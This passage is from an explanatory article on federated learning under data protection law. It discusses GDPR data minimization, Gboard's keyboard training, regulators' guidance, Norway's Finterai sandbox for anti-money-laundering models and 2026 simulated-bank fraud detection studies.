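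Koerner and LaLonde give a more generous account in *Federated learning: Supporting data minimization in AI*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. They credit the method with restricting direct access to personal data and with using only the data necessary for the model to work well. Federated learning does restrict direct access, but it doesn't ensure that only necessary data is used, because federated averaging trains on whatever data the program selects on the phone.

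Federated learning removes the store of personal data on the server but can create a new one on the phone, such as Gboard's cache of training records. The company decides how long the phone keeps that data.

### How many phones are necessary?

Google's two Japanese keyboard models show why reducing the number of people is the hardest step. Each model used 19.5 million contributions, which the older system drew from 8.5 million phones and the newer one from 17.8 million. The newer system used the typing of more than twice as many people, which is worse for data minimization. But because each phone contributed less often on average, its owner got better protection for the same amount of noise. If Google had used only three million phones, each would have contributed six or seven times on average, and Google would have had to accept more noise or a weaker guarantee.

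Article 5(1)(c) does not settle whether to judge data minimization by the number of people involved or by each person's exposure. Google could reasonably argue that it needs the larger number of phones because the law also requires it to protect each person well. This argument works only if Google sets its privacy target beforehand and can defend it. Otherwise it could always justify using more phones by choosing a stricter target.

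None of this shows that the model needed 19.5 million contributions, either. The natural way for the company to show that would be to plot accuracy against the number of phones and stop where the curve flattens. *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (Centre for Information Policy Leadership [CIPL], 2025) recommends this kind of evidence. Its test for organisations includes asking how a smaller dataset would affect results and whether the returns from more data flatten.

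Federated learning works well for drawing such a curve because a company can start with a few phones and add more. Staab and colleagues note that current methods for selecting a useful subset of training data generally require the collector to gather all the data first. By then, the intrusion that minimization is meant to prevent has already happened. But the trial runs would still process people's data, and each would add to the privacy loss of anyone who took part.

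Regulators do enforce limits on how many people's data a project may process. CIPL describes a case in which the CNIL, France's data protection authority, rejected a pharmaceutical company's request to process the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a prostate cancer study. Most of those patients did not have prostate cancer. Federated learning would have reduced the risk by keeping the records inside the centres, but the centres would still have been processing thousands of irrelevant records for the company's project, so much of the reason for the refusal would remain.

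### Data protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR gives federated learning firmer legal support. It requires organisations to build data protection principles, including minimization, into their systems through appropriate technical and organisational measures. Its second paragraph applies this duty to the amount of data collected, the extent of their processing, the period of storage and their accessibility. Federated learning clearly limits access to the data and shortens central storage. It also reduces the amount collected, if one counts only what reaches the company. The extent of processing stays the same or grows, since a phone may go through its data several times.

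The article also requires organisations to consider the state of the art and the cost. This makes federated learning relevant to companies that do not use it. When Google's engineers trained the same next-word network on phones and on a central log, live users could tell little difference between the two versions. A rival that wanted to build a similar keyboard model from logged text would have to explain why it needed the log. According to CIPL's summary, the CNIL similarly advises that where several technical approaches achieve the same result, an organisation should prefer the one that needs the least personal data and poses the lowest privacy risk. The CNIL accepts that decentralised training may still be costly or immature, and for very large models that remains a good reason not to use it.

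The UK's ICO says that federated learning helps with "minimising the personal information processed during a model's training phase". Taken literally, this contradicts the European footnote, because the phones process just as much personal information, but it is accurate for the coordinating organisation, which processes much less. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so the wording may change.

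The ICO advises combining federated learning with other protections, such as secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption, differential privacy and encrypted connections. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on the blog of the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the regulator added that this combination helps to meet the duty of data protection by design. The processing must still be lawful, fair and transparent, and an organisation should not assume that adding noise has made its results anonymous.

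The post also recommends a "motivated intruder" test at each stage, to find out whether a determined person could identify people. The test usually assumes an intruder without specialist skills. Reconstructing records from gradients requires such skills, so an organisation that ran only the usual test could miss the attacks that matter most in a federation.

### Reaching data that firms could not collect

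A company that trains on phones can use data that it would have considered too risky to upload. Phones running Gboard cached more complete text than Google's logs held, and most of it came from chats. Data minimization limits use as well as collection, so collecting less data does not by itself justify Google's wider use of what people type.

Michael Veale, a scholar of digital rights at University College London, has developed this objection furthest, mostly in writing about advertising. In *Adtech's new clothes might redefine privacy more than they reform profiling* (2022), he warned against equating confidentiality with privacy. Companies that cannot see a browsing history can still use it to profile people and target them when they are suggestible. If confidentiality were the only concern, he wrote, profiling could become more invasive and extend to a person's gaze or pulse.

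Veale applies the argument to joint computation in *Rights for Those Who Unwillingly, Unknowingly and Unidentifiably Compute!* (2025). Phones can together build a model of spoken language without revealing what anyone said, but owners have little practical control over whether their phones take part. In *Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power* (2025), Veale argues that the ability to coordinate such a protocol can, in the right conditions, substitute for holding the data. On this view, a law that concentrates on who accumulates data has the wrong focus.

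Federated learning between organisations raises a related worry. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that compliance with privacy law can provide cover for more data consolidation and surveillance, citing cryptographic methods that match datasets from separate organisations. A bank and a shop that jointly train a model on their common customers would be doing something similar. Neither would see the other's records, but the model would learn from combined profiles that neither could have built alone.

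One reply is that the GDPR already covers this. Using data on the device counts as processing, so the company must justify the profile itself, however well it hides the inputs. Using more data can also help meet the GDPR's requirement that data be adequate for their purpose, since a keyboard model trained on short, truncated snippets may serve its users badly. For some purposes, the realistic alternative to federated training is a central database.

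The reply is sound as a statement of the law but weaker as a prediction of how organisations will apply it. The EDPS and AEPD themselves expect federated learning to make proportionality assessments come out more favourably, so some projects that would have failed will pass. That is a benefit when the project is a cancer model that hospitals could not otherwise train, but it is what Veale fears when the project is a more intimate advertising profile. Assessors will catch such a profile only if they examine how the data are used as closely as where they are kept.

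### Checking data that nobody can see

The EDPS and AEPD point out that nobody in a federation can check the training data as a whole. An operator who holds all the data can compare sources, find duplicates and notice that a group of people is missing. The lack of such checks matters directly for minimization, because data below a certain quality are not necessary for training. The phones in India that joined the training of Google's query-suggestion model held data irrelevant to its purpose, and they had processed them before the engineers understood what had happened.

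The available checks have drawbacks. The server can ask clients for statistics about their data, but then more information leaves the device. It can test whether adding a client's update improves the shared model, but only if it sees that update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It can measure how far a client's weights move during training, but the studies that the EDPS and AEPD cite have conflicting findings on whether a larger movement is a good sign.

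Phones can test the model on their own data and report only totals, and the two authorities suggest that clients monitor and rebalance their data locally before training starts. Finding out whether a model works worse for a minority is harder, because somebody has to know who belongs to the minority. A federation may therefore need to collect more data about its members to treat them fairly. CIPL cites a paper in which the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein concluded that processing large datasets to reduce biased results does not violate data minimization.

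### Access, erasure and objection

The GDPR gives people rights to see their data, have it erased and object to its use. Veale, Binns and Ausloos argued in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018) that designs focused on confidentiality can make these rights harder to exercise. In one of their cases, a Transport for London trial tracked phones through the Wi-Fi at 54 Underground stations and gathered more than 500 million connection requests. Transport for London scrambled the phones' hardware addresses but acknowledged that someone might still identify people by matching the records against other datasets.

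Their general argument is that an attacker can tolerate mistakes and may have illegal databases to match against, while the organisation must not make mistakes, because sending one person's records to another would itself usually break the law. So the organisation may be unable to identify a person's records reliably enough to honour a request, even though an attacker could still identify them. The person bears that remaining risk and has lost the means to manage it.

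Their cases did not involve federated learning, but the same problem arises after secure aggregation: if a user asks the company to delete her contribution, it cannot tell which part of the sum was hers. Retraining the model without her phone would mean repeating thousands of rounds. Article 11 of the GDPR partly excuses an organisation that can show it cannot identify the person, unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. This does not cover the right to object, so the company still needs a working way for her to stop taking part.

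Federated learning also strengthens erasure in one respect, because the raw text is on the user's own phone and she can delete it herself. Differential privacy comes close to erasing her from the model in advance, because it limits how much the model can differ from one trained without her phone. The limit keeps that difference small at Gboard's strictest published setting, but at the loosest it is too weak to substitute for deletion. No amount of noise helps with the right of access, because an average over many users does not show what a company inferred from one person's typing.

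Veale and colleagues proposed that organisations build parallel systems for handling requests and state in their impact assessments which rights a design makes harder to use. A federated keyboard could meet much of this proposal by showing its owner the training cache and a list of the models it has contributed to.

### Necessary for how good a model?

Most of these disputes come back to the standard of performance. A poor keyboard model needs far less data than an excellent one, so whoever sets the target also sets the amount of data. Ganesh and colleagues make this explicit by writing minimization as an optimization problem:

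keep as few entries of the dataset as possible, subject to

loss(model trained on the kept entries) − loss(model trained on all entries) ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the loss of quality one is willing to accept. On the bank's telemarketing records, accepting a 2% drop in accuracy made it possible to discard all but 18.75% of the data, and accepting a 5% drop, all but 6.25%. The law does not specify a value for *α*. Both datasets are "limited to what is necessary" for some model, though one is three times the size of the other.

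CIPL would leave the choice largely to the developer. It reads data minimization as a duty to limit data to what is necessary and proportionate, "not to mandate data reduction at the expense of effectiveness or utility". It wants regulators to allow more data where the benefits outweigh the risks, and to allow more flexible retention because developers often cannot predict which data will matter. CIPL is funded in part by the law firm Hunton and more than 85 member companies, who benefit from this reading. But the view is not limited to industry. The CNIL also holds that minimization does not rule out large datasets, and the two German authorities reject the idea that it requires using less data.

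CIPL's argument is weakest where it moves from "large datasets can be necessary" to flexibility about what necessary means. If the purpose is the best possible model, any data that improve it slightly become necessary, and the limit disappears. CIPL itself says that processing must be essential and not merely useful, which is hard to reconcile with keeping data whose relevance may emerge later. The ICO says an organisation should not process more data just because they might be useful in future. CIPL's step-by-step test is better than its general argument because it requires the developer to define success before working out how much data is needed.

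Staab and colleagues define minimization as any change that reduces the information available to some adversary, so federated learning qualifies. They take no position on how much reduction is enough, but they warn that techniques that act only late in the process, such as adding noise to a finished model, only partly meet the legal requirements. In their review, they also found no standard way to measure minimization, so two companies could report opposite results for the same system.

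### The American standards

California's privacy law requires that a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which it collected or processed the information. Federated learning reduces collection, retention and sharing, but not use. The state's regulations tell businesses to consider the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to consumers and any additional safeguards. Federated learning counts in a business's favor as a safeguard, much as it does under Article 25 in Europe, but the business must still consider the minimum information its purpose needs.

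According to CIPL, more than a dozen other states, including Colorado, Virginia and Texas, limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the business has disclosed. A company that discloses "improving our language models" as a purpose can easily meet that limit.

Maryland's law is stricter. According to CIPL, a business there may collect personal data only if doing so is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain the specific product the consumer requested. A keyboard that someone installs will work without training on that person's messages, because the shared model can learn from other people's. A company could respond that it must keep the model up to date to maintain the product, and that the model would fail if everyone opted out. Under this rule, the case for federated training depends on whether maintaining a product for all its users counts as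 maintaining it for each of them.

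## Banks that train together: a Norwegian regulator's supervised trial

Anti-money-laundering law obliges banks to find out who their customers are and what they use their accounts for, so a bank cannot choose to collect little about them. According to DNB's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing*, the Norwegian bank requires new customers to provide identity papers, contact details, citizenship and country of birth. It also asks why they need the account and whether they have ties to politically exposed persons, such as senior politicians. The bank holds this information centrally before any training begins. When banks train a model together, federated learning limits what they share with one another but does not change what each collects.

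Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, wanted to use federated learning against money laundering. A single bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn reliably how they differ from ordinary ones, so monitoring systems flag far too many payments, which staff must check by hand. Banks cannot simply pool their transactions because these contain personal data. Finterai joined the regulatory sandbox of Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, in November 2021, and Finanstilsynet, the country's financial regulator, agreed to help with financial law (Finanstilsynet, 2022).

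In a sandbox project, the authority and a company work through legal questions together. Datatilsynet's *Finterai* reports the conclusions on responsibility, minimization and security. They do not cover how much money laundering the model would catch, and they are neither binding nor an advance approval of the product.

### A model that travels from bank to bank

Škrjanc and Škrjanc (2025), in *Dobre prakse uvajanja UI sistemov*, a Slovenian report on good practice, retell the authority's 2022 final report in detail. In federated averaging, the clients train at the same time and the server averages the results. Finterai's banks train one after another:

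1. A bank asks Finterai for a model and supplies the settings and instructions for training it.
2. Finterai builds the starting model and sends it to the first bank.
3. That bank trains the model on its transactions, its customer records and outside data, such as sanctions lists.
4. The bank returns the whole model. Finterai stores it and checks it for leaked data and bias.
5. Finterai sends the model to the next bank, and the process continues until the model stops improving.
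6. The banks download the finished model and run it on their own transactions.

The banks can train a model together only if their records have the same format. Finterai therefore supplies software that standardizes the records, including the SWIFT messages banks use to send each other payment instructions. The software runs inside each bank, and neither Finterai nor the other banks see the data or what the software learns from it.

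Finterai never sees a transaction, but it holds the model as it was before and after each bank's training. Suppose one weight is 1.00 when the model reaches bank A, 0.94 when it leaves, and 0.97 after bank B has trained it. Finterai can work out that A changed the weight by −0.06 and B by +0.03. Under federated averaging with secure aggregation, the server would learn only the total of the banks' changes. Here each bank starts from the previous bank's result, so there are no simultaneous updates to add up, and the usual masks, which cancel out in the sum, do not work. According to Datatilsynet's report, Finterai implemented secure aggregation differently, partly because of its different use case. That version seems unlikely to hide the models from Finterai, since the company inspects them. If it does not, each bank's contribution is as exposed to Finterai as a phone's was to Gboard's early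 server.

The other banks see less, because Bank B can isolate Bank A's change only if it also knows the version that A received. In a federation of two, B knows that version from the second cycle onwards because it produced it. With ten banks, B sees the combined effect of the other nine banks' changes.

### Who answers for the processing

Datatilsynet concluded that the banks are the controllers, because they always have decisive influence over the purpose and means of the processing. Finterai is probably a processor, an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. Finterai's task is to monitor the models for weaknesses and make sure they contain no personal data. The authority added that a firm answer would require closer examination of the legal basis and the facts.

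A bank that joins such a federation therefore remains responsible to its customers for the training. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, it also needs a contract that binds the processor to the bank's documented instructions and lets the bank audit the processor's work. If the banks jointly decide the model's purpose and design, they may be joint controllers under Article 26 and would then have to agree on who handles customers' requests.

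Contracts and audits can give banks some of the protection that phone users get from cryptography. Five banks can send an auditor to Finterai, check its access logs, and forbid it to compare successive versions of a model, while millions of phone owners cannot inspect Google's servers. The banks can also exchange cryptographic keys directly, which would make it hard for a dishonest server to invent participants. Secure aggregation among phones never fully removed that weakness.

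But a contract can only forbid misuse, not prevent it. Skage's presentation for Finterai, *Angrepsflater innen AI*, raises the possibility of a disloyal employee or a company being taken over by a Chinese buyer. In both cases a stored model is readable, whereas a masked update would stay masked. Banks that have the resources for both contracts and masking have good reason to use both.

### Minimization when the law requires collection

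Data minimization limits data to what a purpose requires, and preventing money laundering requires a lot of it. Banks must collect more about higher-risk customers, so the amount varies. Datatilsynet found that this makes it hard to set a list of data categories that every bank must have before it can take part.

If the shared model used the source of each customer's wealth, a bank that asks only high-risk customers about this would have to start asking pensioners with small savings accounts. Federated learning would then increase the personal data that banks collect, although its inventors presented it as a way to collect less.

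Datatilsynet did not rule out a short list of common categories, but to meet the minimization requirement, it wanted the system to let banks wait to obtain personal data until they know they will use it. For example, a shared model could start from the payment records that every bank already has and request more details only about payments that look suspicious. The model would then have to handle missing values in its training data.

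According to Škrjanc and Škrjanc, the final report also concluded that banks cannot fulfil their legal duty to minimize data if a supplier's system does not let them select fields or limit what goes into training. Using such a system might therefore be unlawful. This makes minimization a design requirement for Finterai, even if the company is only a processor.

### A low risk that is hard to evaluate

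Datatilsynet judged the risk of model inversion, meaning the reconstruction of personal data from access to trained models, "to be low but also difficult to evaluate". It said federated learning reduced the need to share data and let each bank rely largely on its own security staff. It also warned that the method was relatively new and that Finterai's solution made extensive use of cloud services, which require their own expertise.

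Finterai took the problem seriously. According to Skage, the sandbox project revealed that models can learn things nobody intended, and that this is hard to prevent or check. Finterai moves models between companies, which works only if the models do not memorize data, and Skage concedes that this is difficult to guarantee. The presentation recommends treating models as personal data, keeping them small and simple, avoiding fully connected layers and attacking one's own model before someone else does. It also notes that data is difficult to extract and that the results are often noisy or partly invented.

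Later research casts doubt on whether the risk is "low". Diana and colleagues showed that a server can recover whole tables of records by manipulating a fully connected network. Finterai handles every model as it passes from one bank to the next, so it is in a position to attempt such an attack. The banks can defend themselves by checking that the weights they receive look like an honest continuation of the last version, and by taking many local training steps.

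### Five simulated banks in 2026

The Norwegian project left open how well a shared model would work. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues tested this for payment fraud in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026). The team came from the chip company NVIDIA, the security firm DeepTempo, and the banks J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada.

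Each of five simulated banks had 200,000 artificial transaction records, of which 0.5 to 0.6% were fraudulent. The frauds followed four rules: a phone mast far from the customer's address, a large payment from a new account, a payment from a long-dormant account, and unusually frequent activity. No bank's training data included all four types. The banks trained a small fully connected network with three hidden layers, using ordinary federated averaging.

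Roth and colleagues measured performance by the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of frauds caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a bank has 1,000 frauds and its model catches 900 of them while raising 100 false alarms, the model's precision, recall and F1-score are all 0.9.

| Training | Privacy noise | Mean F1-score |
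|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | None | 0.643 |
| Federated, 20 rounds | None | 0.903 |
| All records pooled | None | 0.925 |
| Federated, 100 rounds | None | 0.920 |
| Federated, 100 rounds | *ε* = 50 | 0.889 |
| Federated, 100 rounds | *ε* = 10 | 0.879 |
| Federated, 100 rounds | *ε* = 1 | 0.791 |

The federated model performed nearly as well as the model trained on pooled records, and it made most of its gains within three to five rounds. Some banks scored above 0.94 on a type of fraud absent from their own training data.

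Much of the gap between 0.643 and 0.903 comes from the design of the test. The score averages over all fraud types, so a bank that trained alone was tested on frauds it had never seen. The same four rules generated the fraud at every bank, so what one bank learned carried over easily to the others. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that real fraud types overlap and that real criminals adapt. The Norwegian research institute Norsk Regnesentral says more generally, in the seminar presentation *Datadrevet antihvitvasking og svindeldeteksjon* (2026), that a lack of open datasets pushes researchers towards synthetic data and that the relevance of their results is unclear. It also reports that SpareBank 1, an alliance of Norwegian banks, benefits from a model shared across its members, which suggests that the gain is real even if its size is unknown.

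A second experiment had a similar result. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) used 284,807 card transactions and ten simulated banks, and added secure aggregation. Recall rose to 91.2%, from an average of 68% for banks training alone. But recall does not count false alarms, which were the Norwegian banks' main complaint.

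### What the noise protects

J.P. Morgan's public account makes the privacy protections sound stronger than the paper does. J.P. Morgan wrote that each institution trained on its own data and that the models shared encrypted updates. The paper describes only synthetic data on machines in NVIDIA's cloud, and it leaves secure aggregation to later work. Encrypting the updates in transit does not stop the server from reading each bank's weights. The simulated banks also sent their training metrics to a central tracking server.

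The main protection was therefore differential privacy, which each bank applied during its own training by clipping the gradient of every transaction and adding noise before sending anything. Unlike with Gboard, nobody had to trust the server to do this. Banks can apply differential privacy locally more easily than phones can because each bank has many thousands of records and can sample them at random, which strengthens the guarantee for a given amount of noise.

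The guarantee covers a single transaction, not a customer. For someone with 20 payments in the data, an *ε* of 1 per transaction adds up to about 20. At an *ε* of 10, even one transaction can shift an attacker's odds by a factor of about 22,000. Gboard's budgets, by contrast, cover everything a phone contributes to a model, with a *δ* 100,000 times smaller than the one in Roth and colleagues' example settings.

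Stricter privacy settings reduced performance more than they did for Gboard. Roth and colleagues warn that even a drop of 0.04 in the F1-score, roughly the loss at an *ε* of 10, measurably affects fraud caught and false alarms at high volumes. *DPxFin* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by adapting the noise to a reputation score for each institution. In tests, the system withstood an attack designed to reconstruct tables of data. With unequal noise, though, a customer's protection would depend partly on how the federation rates their bank.

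In a guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the UK's ICO advises organisations to assess four risks: that an attacker observes gradients, follows the model's changes over time, sees one client's update, or manipulates the model. Adding noise during local training limits the first three, at least for single transactions. Roth and colleagues did not test manipulation because they assumed that every participant was honest. This matters in banking because a corrupt insider could train the shared model to overlook a particular pattern. Roth and colleagues propose secure aggregation as a remedy, but it would hide the individual updates in which the other banks might notice the tampering.

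### The chain across banks

Panth and Nigam point out that launderers spread transactions over dozens of banks because no single bank can then see the whole pattern. When banks train a shared model as Finterai or Roth and colleagues did, each bank still trains on its own transactions and runs the finished model on them. The model can learn from many banks' examples, which addresses the shortage Finterai started from, but it cannot follow money from one bank to the next. Tracing a particular chain of payments requires banks to exchange information about particular customers.

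In a later sandbox project, Eika, an alliance of almost 50 local savings banks, and the consultancy KPMG explored sharing customer information directly to fight economic crime. They concluded that current rules leave some, but limited, scope for it, according to Datatilsynet. DNB, Nordea, Eika and SpareBank 1 then examined payment fraud with Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet. *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet* (Hafsmoe and Bull-Berg, 2026) describes the aim as identifying how far the law, particularly Norway's act on financial institutions, lets payment providers share data to prevent, investigate or uncover fraud. Finanstilsynet has proposed simpler and wider rules for sharing information between financial firms. Direct sharing gives customers' details to other institutions, which federated learning was meant to avoid.
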